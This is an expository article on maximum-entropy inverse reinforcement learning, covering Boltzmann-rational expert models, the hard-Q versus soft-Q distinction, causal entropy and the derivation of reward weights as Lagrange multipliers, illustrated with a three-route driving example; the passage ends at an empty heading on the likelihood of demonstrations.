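# Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning: the Boltzmann-rational expert, the likelihood, and the adversarial inner loop

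## Inferring a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes demonstrations from an expert, such as a taxi driver or helicopter pilot, and looks for a reward function that would explain them. A reward function is a rule that scores each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with this function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Maximum-entropy IRL, or MaxEnt IRL, is a family of probabilistic IRL methods. They assume that the expert takes better courses of action exponentially more often than worse ones, and they select the reward function that makes the recorded demonstrations most likely.

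Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, posed the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They had two uses in mind: teaching a machine a skill by example, and finding out what reward a natural system is optimising. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a model of route preferences for Google Maps as the largest published application they know of. It has 360 million parameters, uses data from 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

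### Markov decision processes

The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It has states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, a reward $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$ ($\gamma$ can equal 1 if every run ends). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In IRL, everything except the reward is usually known.

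A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Acting on a policy produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, one sequence of states and actions from start to end, with probability

$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Only the $\pi$ factors are the expert's doing; the rest is the environment. The return of a trajectory is its discounted total reward, and the expected return of a policy is the average over the trajectories it produces:

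$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Much of the early work takes the reward to be a weighted sum of known features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. For a car these might record whether it has just hit something, or whether it is in the middle lane. The feature expectations of a policy are the discounted totals of those features that it runs up on average:

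$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad\text{so that}\qquad J(\pi) = w\cdot\mu(\pi).$$

Finer-grained than this is the occupancy measure, the discounted expected number of visits to each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

The expected return is the sum of the entries of $\rho_\pi$, each multiplied by the reward for its state-action pair: $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. Two policies with the same occupancy measure therefore have the same expected return under any reward that depends only on the state and action. A table of non-negative numbers is an occupancy measure only if the total for each state equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into that state.

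### Three routes from A to B

As a running example, consider a driver who regularly goes from A to B. The driver can take a direct road or a turning that soon splits into two side streets, both of which lead to B, so there are three routes. As an MDP, this has two states where the driver has a choice (A and the fork after the turning), deterministic transitions and no discounting. The direct road has an unknown reward $\theta$, and the side streets have reward 0. The driver took the direct road in six of ten recorded trips.

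The layout comes from a figure in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which introduced the MaxEnt approach. The paper applies it to the full-size version of this problem, using over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers on a map of Pittsburgh with more than 300,000 road segments.

### Why not simply copy the driver?

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning on recorded state-action pairs to predict the expert's action from the state. It does not assume that the expert is pursuing a goal, and it produces only a policy, not a reward function.

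Copying the expert's behaviour is enough for some purposes, but a reward is more useful when conditions change. If the council closes the direct road, a cloned policy that takes it 60 per cent of the time is no use for the new map, whereas a planner can still work out a new route from a reward based on speed, road type and turns. Ziebart and colleagues relied on this when they assumed that drivers weigh road features in the same way whatever their destination, which let them learn one set of weights from thousands of trips to different places. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that blindly following the expert's trajectory would fail in highway driving because the traffic is different every time. They described reinforcement learning as founded on the presupposition that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable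 definition of the task".

Economists infer preferences from behaviour for a similar reason. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past behaviour alone is hardly any guide to the effects of a lower one. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed what people with those preferences would do under other rates.

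One could also write the reward by hand, but this is difficult. Abbeel and Ng said they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for driving well. In practice, engineers adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right.

### A reward of zero explains everything

All this assumes that the inferred reward is the right one, but demonstrations alone are not enough to identify it. For example, a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any expert behaviour, because every policy then has an expected return of zero and is therefore optimal.

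Nor is it an isolated freak. Write $V^\pi(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$, and take the simple case where the reward depends only on the state and the policy always picks one action, $\pi(s)$, in each state. As Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives from the definition of optimality, the policy is optimal exactly when

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V^\pi(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s') \quad\text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

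In words, no other action leads on average to better next states. Since $V^\pi$ is linear in the reward, these conditions are linear inequalities in the reward. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, and any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. More data does not remove this ambiguity, because the inequalities already assume complete knowledge of the policy. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward never changes which policy is best. But Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that many of the rewards consistent with the demonstrations lead to different optimal policies, though these may differ only in states that the expert never visited.

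In the three-route example, if $\theta$ is positive, the direct road is the only optimal choice, and if $\theta$ is negative, an optimal driver never takes it. The driver took the direct road on some of the ten trips and other routes on the rest. If we assume the driver is perfectly optimal, $\theta$ must therefore be zero, which is the useless answer.

### Margins

Ng and Russell addressed the degeneracy with a heuristic. Among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, they preferred one that makes it better than the alternatives by as much as possible. Their linear program maximises the gap in value between the best action and the next best, summed over all states, while favouring small rewards (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). A reward of zero produces no gap, so it is no longer an attractive solution.

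Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, applied the idea to entire demonstrated routes. For each demonstration $i$, with feature expectations $\mu_i$, they required

$$w\cdot\mu_i + \zeta_i \;\ge\; \max_\pi\big[\,w\cdot\mu(\pi) + L_i(\pi)\,\big].$$

The loss $L_i(\pi)$ measures how far a policy departs from the demonstration, so the required margin is larger for a very different route than for a nearly identical one. The slack $\zeta_i \ge 0$ lets a demonstration violate this requirement with a penalty, and the method looks for weights $w$ that keep both the total slack and the size of $w$ small.

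The slack allows for imperfect demonstrations, but handles them crudely. Suppose the loss in the ten-trip example is 1 for any route other than the one the driver took, and the penalty on the size of $\theta$ is very light. For $\theta$ between 0 and 1, each direct trip then needs slack of $1-\theta$ and each side-street trip needs $1+\theta$. The total is $6(1-\theta) + 4(1+\theta) = 10 - 2\theta$, which falls until $\theta = 1$. Beyond that, the direct trips need no slack but the side-street trips need more and more, so the total rises. The solution is therefore $\theta = 1$, and it would be the same if nine of the ten trips were direct. A driver who barely favours the direct road and one who nearly always takes it receive the same reward, and the best policy for that reward is to take the direct road every time.

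Ziebart and colleagues argued that maximum margin planning has difficulty when no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than every alternative. They thought this was common, since people are imperfect and the model of the environment may omit things the expert was responding to. On 7,403 held-out taxi trips, their maximum-entropy method did slightly better. Its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the driver's route, against 75.3 per cent for maximum margin planning. The larger difference is that maximum margin planning does not assign probabilities to routes.

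### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng had taken another way out, which was to stop asking for the true reward. If the expert's reward is $w^*\cdot\phi$ for some unknown weights of length at most 1, then any policy $\tilde\pi$ whose feature expectations lie within $\epsilon$ of the expert's, $\mu_E$, satisfies

$$\big|w^*\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w^*\cdot\mu_E\big| \;\le\; \|w^*\|\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon.$$

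It does as well as the expert, to within $\epsilon$, on a reward that nobody has identified.

To find such a policy, their algorithm keeps a growing list of candidates. In each round, it picks the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the widest margin, solves the MDP for those weights, and adds the optimal policy to the list. It stops when the margin has shrunk to $\epsilon$, at which point some random mixture of the listed policies has feature expectations close to the expert's. They proved that the number of rounds is modest and that the number of demonstrations required depends on the number of features but not on the number of states. The drawback is that the algorithm must solve an MDP from scratch in every round.

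For the driver there is a single feature, which is 1 on the direct road and 0 elsewhere, and the expert's average is 0.6. If the list starts with a policy that never takes the direct road, the first round finds the policy that always does. After that, no weight, positive or negative, scores the expert above both policies, so the margin is zero and the algorithm stops with a final weight of zero. The mixture picks one policy at the start of each trip, "always direct" with probability 0.6 and "never" with probability 0.4. This matches the expert's frequency but gives no estimate of $\theta$. Abbeel and Ng warned that their method does not necessarily recover the reward.

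Feature matching also leaves part of the behaviour undetermined. The side streets could get 20 per cent each, or one could get all 40, and the direct road's share would be 60 per cent either way. Ziebart and colleagues objected that many mixtures match the same features and that the method gives no way to choose between them.

### Entropy and divergence

Their own way of choosing uses entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

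$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome is certain and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. With natural logarithms, an even split among the three routes has entropy 1.10. Shares of 60, 20 and 20 per cent have entropy 0.95, and shares of 60, 40 and 0 per cent have entropy 0.67. The last split favours one side street over the other, although the feature average gives no evidence for that preference.

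A related quantity, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, compares two distributions:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ is the average log-probability lost by using $q$ instead of $p$ to predict outcomes drawn from $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on their order. If $p$ is the 60-40-0 split and $q$ is 60-20-20, the divergence is 0.28. If the two are swapped, it is infinite, because $q$ then assigns zero probability to a street that drivers use one time in five.

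A driver who always took the better route would have taken the direct road ten times out of ten, however small the bonus $\theta$ was. Six out of ten must therefore reflect both the size of the bonus and how reliably the driver acts on it. We can't tell how large $\theta$ is without a model of the expert that gives the probability of taking the direct road for each possible $\theta$.

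## What it means for an expert to be Boltzmann-rational

Suppose first that the driver makes a single decision: at A, they pick one of three routes, worth $\theta$, 0 and 0. If $u(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the softmax rule gives the probability of choosing it as

$$P(a) = \frac{\exp(u(a)/\alpha)}{\sum_b \exp(u(b)/\alpha)}.$$

An expert who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. The name comes from statistical physics, where a formula of the same form gives the probability of finding a particle at a given energy. Economists call the rule the multinomial logit. The temperature $\alpha > 0$ sets how random the expert's choices are.

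The expert's choice probabilities depend only on differences in value, because $P(a)/P(b) = \exp\big((u(a)-u(b))/\alpha\big)$. If one of two options is worth 1 more than the other, the expert picks it 73 per cent of the time at temperature 1, practically always at temperature 0.1, and 52.5 per cent of the time at temperature 10. As the temperature falls towards zero, the expert becomes a perfect optimiser. As it rises without limit, all options become equally likely and the choices carry no information about the reward.

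With this rule, the driver's six direct trips out of ten do give an estimate of $\theta$. At temperature 1, the direct road's probability is $e^\theta/(e^\theta+2)$, which equals 0.6 when $\theta = \log 3 \approx 1.10$. At temperature 2, the estimate would be 2.20. Doubling all the values and the temperature leaves the probabilities unchanged, so choices determine only the ratio of reward to temperature. Ziebart and colleagues leave the temperature out of their formulas, which amounts to setting it to 1.

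In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived a rule of this kind from the axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. The axiom implies that each option has a fixed weight and that people choose it with probability proportional to that weight. The softmax rule sets the weight of option $a$ to $\exp(u(a)/\alpha)$.

The axiom is stronger than it looks, and it can fail when two options are nearly identical. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in color. The axiom requires the odds between the car and the red bus to stay even, so each of the three options gets a probability of one third. In reality, the commuter would presumably still drive half the time.

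### The logit from hidden shocks

In the 1970s, the economist Daniel McFadden gave a reason for using exponentials, rather than some other increasing function, that does not require the person to choose randomly. Suppose the driver always takes the best route, but route $a$ is worth $u(a)+\varepsilon(a)$ on a given day. The term $\varepsilon(a)$ is a preference shock, such as roadworks or an errand on the way, that the driver knows about and the observer does not.

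Let the shocks be independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve used to model extremes such as the year's worst flood. Apart from a constant shift that is the same for all options, a Gumbel shock of scale $\alpha$ falls below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-x/\alpha})$. Let $w_b = \exp(u(b)/\alpha)$ and $W = \sum_b w_b$. Then the total worth of option $b$ falls below $t$ with probability $\exp(-w_b e^{-t/\alpha})$.

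For option $a$ to win with a worth of $t$, it has to land at $t$ and all the others have to land below. Multiplying these probabilities and integrating over $t$ gives

$$P(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{w_a}{\alpha}\,e^{-t/\alpha}\exp\!\big(-W e^{-t/\alpha}\big)\,dt = \int_0^\infty w_a e^{-Wz}\,dz = \frac{w_a}{W},$$

with the substitution $z = e^{-t/\alpha}$. This is the softmax rule, and the temperature has turned out to be the scale of the shocks. At temperature 1 their standard deviation is about 1.28.

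The best option is worth less than $t$ only if every option is, which has probability $\exp(-We^{-t/\alpha})$. That is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by $\alpha\log W$. If the shocks average zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\big(u(a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big] = \alpha\log\sum_a \exp(u(a)/\alpha).$$

With two or more options, this log-sum-exp is larger than the largest $u(a)$. For example, two options worth 0 each are together worth $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ at temperature 1, because the driver can take whichever is better that day.

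Gumbel shocks are assumed mostly for convenience. Rawat and Rust call the assumption restrictive, and note that normally distributed shocks would not give a closed-form formula. The assumption that fails for the two buses is independence, because anything that makes the red bus attractive this morning also makes the blue one attractive.

### From one choice to a sequence

A driver crossing a city makes many choices, and each one affects which choices come later. Researchers have extended the softmax rule to this setting in several ways, and they do not agree on which deserves the name. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "Boltzmann-rational" for a model built on ordinary optimal values. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, use it for both "hard-Q" and "soft-Q" experts. (What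 Skalse and Abate call the temperature is also $1/\alpha$, so that a high value means a nearly perfect expert.)

Ziebart and colleagues applied the rule to whole trajectories. If every action has a certain outcome, then choosing a sequence of actions is the same as choosing a trajectory, and this trajectory model is

$$p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp(R(\tau)/\alpha), \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'}\exp(R(\tau')/\alpha).$$

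Here $R(\tau)$ is the total reward of the trajectory, and $Z$, the partition function, is a sum over everything the expert could have done. For random environments, they also weighted each trajectory by the environment's own probabilities:

$$p(\tau) \;\propto\; q(\tau)\exp(R(\tau)/\alpha), \qquad q(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

They presented this as an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) later derived the same formula without the approximation, by minimising a KL divergence.

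The hard-Q model applies the softmax rule to one action at a time. Ramachandran and Amir used it in 2007 for Bayesian IRL, which infers a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single best one. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting perfectly from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a'), \qquad \pi(a\mid s)\propto\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha).$$

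This expert is odd because they plan as if all their later choices will be perfect, but then choose imperfectly.

The soft-Q model replaces the maximum with a log-sum-exp. It is the model that Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, arrived at, and most later MaxEnt methods build on it. Its soft value functions satisfy the soft Bellman equations:

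$$Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{\text{soft}}(s'),$$

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \alpha\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\alpha\big),$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \exp\big((Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s))/\alpha\big).$$

If the task has a last step, one can solve these equations backwards from that step. If the task never ends and $\gamma$ is below 1, repeatedly applying the first two equations converges to their unique solution from any starting guess. As the temperature falls to zero, the log-sum-exp becomes a maximum and the soft values become the ordinary ones.

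Rearranging the last equation gives $V_{\text{soft}}(s) = Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - \alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for every action. Averaging over the expert's own choices then gives

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s) = \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s)).$$

The soft value is therefore expected reward plus $\alpha$ times the entropy of the choices. The soft-Q policy is the one that maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\big]$.

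### Label bias

The hard-Q model differs from the other two models on the three routes from A to B. Let $\theta = 0$, so that all three routes are equally good, and set the temperature to 1. In the trajectory model, each route has weight $e^0 = 1$ and therefore probability 1/3.

At A, the hard-Q expert values the direct road at 0. It also values the turning at 0, because the best continuation from the fork is worth 0, so it takes each with probability 1/2. At the fork it chooses evenly between the two side streets, so it takes each with probability 1/4 overall.

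For the soft-Q expert, the fork has value $\log(e^0+e^0) = \log 2$. At A, the turning therefore has weight 2 and the direct road has weight 1, so the driver takes the turning with probability 2/3. Each side street has probability 1/3, as in the trajectory model.

The agreement is not a coincidence. When outcomes are certain and there is no discounting, $Q_{\text{soft}}(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t)+V_{\text{soft}}(s_{t+1})$. Multiplying the action probabilities along a trajectory then cancels all the intermediate values and leaves

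$$\prod_t\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = \exp\big((R(\tau)-V_{\text{soft}}(s_0))/\alpha\big).$$

This is the trajectory model, with $\log Z = V_{\text{soft}}(s_0)/\alpha$. The enormous sum over trajectories is thus hidden inside a value function.

Ziebart and colleagues call the hard-Q model's behaviour label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words in a sentence. The model divides probability between routes only at the junction where they part, so a route that shares its first stretch with many others gets a low probability. The result depends on the direction of travel. If the side streets reach B separately, a driver going home from B chooses among all three roads at once, and the model gives each a probability of 1/3.

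Under the hard-Q model, the worst route can even be the most likely. When $\theta = -0.5$, the direct road is worse than either side street, but this model gives it a probability of 38 per cent and each side street 31 per cent. The soft-Q model gives the direct road 23 per cent and each side street 38 per cent.

This affects the inferred reward. If the driver takes the direct road on 60 per cent of trips, the estimate of $\theta$ is $\log 1.5 = 0.41$ under the hard-Q model and 1.10 under the soft-Q model. If the share is 40 per cent, the estimates have opposite signs. The hard-Q estimate is −0.41, which would mean the driver dislikes the direct road, while the soft-Q estimate is +0.29.

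On the Pittsburgh taxi data, the hard-Q model's route match was 77.3 per cent, compared with 78.8 per cent for the trajectory model. Its average log-probability for a trip was −7.91, compared with −6.85. The gap in log-probability may be partly an artefact, because Ziebart and colleagues saved time by spreading the trajectory model's probability over a limited set of reasonably good routes. Leaving out the bad routes raises the probability of each route that remains.

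A third each may also be wrong, because the side streets may be like the red and blue buses. If the turning led to 100 interchangeable lanes, the soft-Q model would predict that 99 per cent of drivers take it, and the hard-Q model would still predict half. Which is more sensible depends on whether the lanes are real alternatives to the driver or just separate lines on the map.

### A sure thing and a gamble

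Transitions in the road network are deterministic, so the taxi data could not show how the models handle chance. Consider an expert who can choose a sure reward of 1 or a gamble that pays +3 or −3 with equal probability, which is worth 0 on average. At temperature 1, the soft-Q model predicts that the expert takes the gamble with probability $1/(1+e)$, or 27 per cent. The hard-Q model gives the same probability, because there is only one decision.

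The trajectory model assigns a weight of $e^1 = 2.72$ to the sure reward, $\tfrac12e^3 = 10.04$ to winning the gamble, and $\tfrac12e^{-3} = 0.02$ to losing it. The gamble's share of the total weight is 10.07 out of 12.79, or 79 per cent.

The model also implies that the expert wins in 99.8 per cent of the trajectories where it gambles, although the coin is fair. No policy could produce this distribution, since the expert has no control over the coin. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) states more generally that, in a random environment, the maximum-entropy distribution over paths may not factor into a policy and the environment's true dynamics.

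Gleave and Toyer describe the error as letting the expert trade some reward for a good outcome. Moving the environment's probabilities into the exponent adds their logarithms to the reward, so the winning trajectory scores $3-\log 2 = 2.31$, as if the expert could guarantee the win by giving up 0.69. The losing trajectory has almost no effect. If the loss were 100 instead of 3, the trajectory model would still have the expert take the gamble 79 per cent of the time, while the soft-Q expert would almost never take it.

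Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reaches the trajectory model by a different route, which makes the bias easier to see. Each step counts as "optimal" with a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. One then assumes that every step was optimal and asks which actions probably came before. This is a bit like studying people who became rich overnight. A lot of them will have bought lottery tickets, but that does not make buying a ticket a good decision. In Levine's equations, without discounting and at temperature 1, the value of an action is

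$$r(s,a)+\log\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\exp V(s')\big] \qquad\text{instead of}\qquad r(s,a)+\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V_{\text{soft}}(s')\big].$$

For the gamble, the left-hand expression equals 2.31 and the right-hand one equals 0. Taking the exponential before averaging lets one very good outcome outweigh all the others.

The remedy is to separate the expert's randomness from the environment's. The entropy of a distribution over trajectories has two parts, one from the expert's choices and one from the environment. Maximising their sum rewards the expert for choosing actions with random outcomes, a benefit that *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls "bonus entropy". Without the weights $q(\tau)$, a coin toss that changes nothing would turn one trajectory into two and so double the weight of the action before it. The weights remove that bonus, but the distribution over outcomes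 still shifts towards the lucky ones, as it did with the gamble.

Causal entropy includes only the expert's part:

$$H_{\text{causal}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Maximising expected reward plus $\alpha$ times this quantity changes only the policy. The transition probabilities keep their true values, and we average over the environment's randomness before exponentiating. As Ziebart and colleagues put it in 2010, future states have no causal influence over earlier actions, because the expert does not yet know what they will be.

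The exact formula behind the 2008 approximation breaks this rule in another way. In that formula, all the outcomes are drawn in advance and the expert knows them when choosing. This expert gambles 88 per cent of the time when the coin is going to win and 2 per cent when it is going to lose, which averages to 45 per cent.

In IRL the bias works in reverse. Suppose a soft-Q expert takes the gamble 27 per cent of the time, and someone who knows the gamble's payoffs uses the trajectory model to estimate the value of the sure option. The estimate is 3.3, but the true value is 1. Because the trajectory model is biased towards risky choices, it can fit the expert's ordinary caution only by overestimating the value of the sure option.

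### Where the randomness comes from

The formulas do not explain why the expert's choices vary. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues allowed that the person may be acting on information the observer lacks, or that the process of choosing may itself be random.

John Rust argued in 1987 that the observer lacks some of the information the expert acts on. He studied Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines of city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. The data included each engine's mileage, but Zurcher could also consider things that were not in the data. Rust modelled these as Gumbel shocks, one for each possible action. Zurcher sees the current shocks but not the future ones, and he always takes the action with the highest $Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, so from his own point of view he is a perfect optimiser.

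The value of reaching the next state is then the expected worth of the best option there, the log-sum-exp from McFadden's problem. The soft Bellman equations follow without any mention of entropy, but entropy still enters through the shocks. Rawat and Rust show that when the expert takes an action of probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, the shock attached to it averages $-\alpha\log\pi(a\mid s)$, since an unlikely option needs a large shock to be chosen. For a driver with a 60-20-20 split at temperature 1, this is 0.51 on direct trips and 1.61 on the others. The average over all trips is 0.95, the entropy of the split.

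The model's weak point is its assumption that shocks are independent over time. An engine that sounds bad this month will probably sound bad next month, and the model can't account for that. Rawat and Rust attribute this assumption to computational considerations.

People in machine learning more often read the randomness as error. Gleave and Toyer say that the entropy bonus lets the algorithm treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. This makes sense for the hard-Q model, where mistakes that lose more value are rarer. It is hard to reconcile with the soft-Q model. At the fork with two side streets worth 0, the soft value is 0.69. Someone who sometimes makes mistakes can't do better at the fork than someone who never does, so mistakes alone can't justify a value above the maximum.

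One can also take the soft-Q objective literally and suppose that the expert likes being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why people should care about a policy's entropy. In the economic theory, people care about a policy only insofar as it gets them what they want.

Skalse and Abate partly defend the entropy term with the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if no connection goes wrong. A traveller with limited planning ability may prefer the direct train because it is less sensitive to mistakes, and the entropy term roughly captures this preference. But the example justifies preferring situations where mistakes matter less, and entropy is only a proxy for that.

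The randomness may instead come from the effort of learning about the options. In a model that Matejka and McKay published in 2015, a person decides how much to learn before choosing. Learning lowers utility in proportion to the information gained, measured by entropy, so it can be rational to stay partly ignorant. The resulting choice probabilities take the softmax form, with extra weight on options that looked better beforehand. The temperature is the utility lost per unit of information. This gives entropy a role that an economist can accept, but Rawat and Rust point out that the model covers only a single decision. In a sequence of decisions, the person learns along the way, so their current beliefs would have to become part of the state.

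Jarrett and colleagues list a related family of planners that incur a penalty, $\alpha$ times a KL divergence, for departing from a default policy. When the default is to choose uniformly at random among a fixed set of actions, subtracting this penalty is the same as adding the entropy bonus, up to a constant. The Boltzmann-rational expert can therefore be read as one that is penalized for departing from uniformly random choice.

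The economists' objection makes no difference to the fit. Rawat and Rust themselves show that an expert with hidden Gumbel shocks and an expert who values entropy have the same soft Q-values and choice probabilities. The two are therefore indistinguishable in records of states and actions, and someone who only wants to predict the next trip doesn't need to know which account is right.

Someone who wants to give advice does need to know whether the side-street trips are mistakes. Suppose a navigation app could send the driver with $\theta = 1.10$ at temperature 1 down the direct road every time. If the side-street trips are mistakes, the driver currently averages $0.6\times1.10 = 0.66$ per trip and would gain 0.44 by following the app. If the driver has good reasons for them that are missing from the app's data, choosing freely is worth an average of $\log(e^\theta+2) = \log 5 = 1.61$ per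 trip, and following the app would lower that by 0.51.

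## From maximum entropy to maximum likelihood

Ziebart and colleagues derived the soft-Q model in 2010 from the principle of maximum entropy, not from hidden shocks, mistakes or the effort of learning, which are other accounts of why a person might choose as the model predicts. Under this principle, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward in 1957, if several probability distributions agree with everything you know, you choose the one with the highest entropy. Any other choice would add a pattern for which you have no evidence. Jaynes was thinking of statistical mechanics, where a few measured averages are all you know about the state of an enormous number of particles. In IRL, the known averages are the expert's feature expectations $\mu_E$, and the unknown is the policy.

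### The matching problem

Among all policies that match the expert's feature expectations, the principle picks the one with the greatest causal entropy:

$$\max_\pi\; H_{\text{causal}}(\pi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mu(\pi)=\mu_E.$$

Any solution keeps Abbeel and Ng's guarantee that the policy earns as much reward as the expert under every reward function that is linear in the features. Maximizing entropy also selects one of the many matching policies, which for the driver is the 60-20-20 split.

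Larger problems need more machinery. Action probabilities multiply along a trajectory, so $\mu(\pi)$ is not linear in the policy, and Gleave and Toyer note that the problem as written is not convex in general. A change of variables fixes this. If $\rho(s)=\sum_a\rho(s,a)$ is the total number of discounted visits to a state, then $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\rho(s)$, and

$$H_{\text{causal}} = -\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\log\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\rho(s)}.$$

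This is a concave function of the occupancy measure, and both the matching constraint and the flow constraints on $\rho$ are linear. Any local maximum is therefore global, and we can find it with Lagrange multipliers. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) uses the same rewriting in terms of $\rho$ for large populations of interacting agents.

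### Multipliers become reward weights

Give each feature a multiplier, collect the multipliers in a vector $w$, and add the constraint to the objective:

$$\Lambda(\pi,w) = H_{\text{causal}}(\pi) + w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu_E\big).$$

Now hold $w$ fixed and look for the best policy. The term $w\cdot\mu_E$ does not depend on the policy, so it can be ignored. The term $w\cdot\mu(\pi)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ under the reward $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$. What remains to be maximised is

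$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(w\cdot\phi(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

which is the soft-Q objective at temperature 1. The problem did not mention a reward, but the multipliers have taken the place of reward weights.

To see why the solution is a softmax, start with the last step. In state $s$, let $q(a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and choose probabilities $p(a)$ to maximise $\sum_a p(a)\big(q(a)-\log p(a)\big)$. They have to sum to one, which needs a multiplier of its own, $\lambda$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(a)$ to zero gives

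$$q(a)-\log p(a)-1-\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p(a)=\exp\big(q(a)-(1+\lambda)\big).$$

These probabilities sum to one only if $1+\lambda=\log\sum_b\exp q(b)$, which is the soft value of the state, $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$. So $p$ is the softmax of $q$, and $q(a)-\log p(a)$ equals $V_{\text{soft}}(s)$ for every action. The soft value is therefore also the maximum, over policies, of expected $q$ plus entropy at this state.

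One step earlier, the problem is the same except that $q(a)$ also includes the expected discounted value of the next state, $\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_{\text{soft}}(s')$. Repeating this back to the first step gives the soft Bellman equations with $r=w\cdot\phi$.

Gleave and Toyer say only that the similarity to the ordinary Bellman equations "somewhat" justifies reading $w$ as reward weights. A multiplier directly measures how much entropy the policy must give up for a little more of a feature. If the direct road must have a share $c$, the highest possible entropy is $-c\log c-(1-c)\log\frac{1-c}{2}$. Its slope at $c=0.6$ is $-\log 3$, so the multiplier for the direct road is $\log 3\approx1.10$, and requiring 61 per cent instead of 60 would lower the highest possible entropy by about 0.011. The matching problem contains no temperature, so its multipliers are rewards in units of the temperature.

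### The likelihood of the demonstrations

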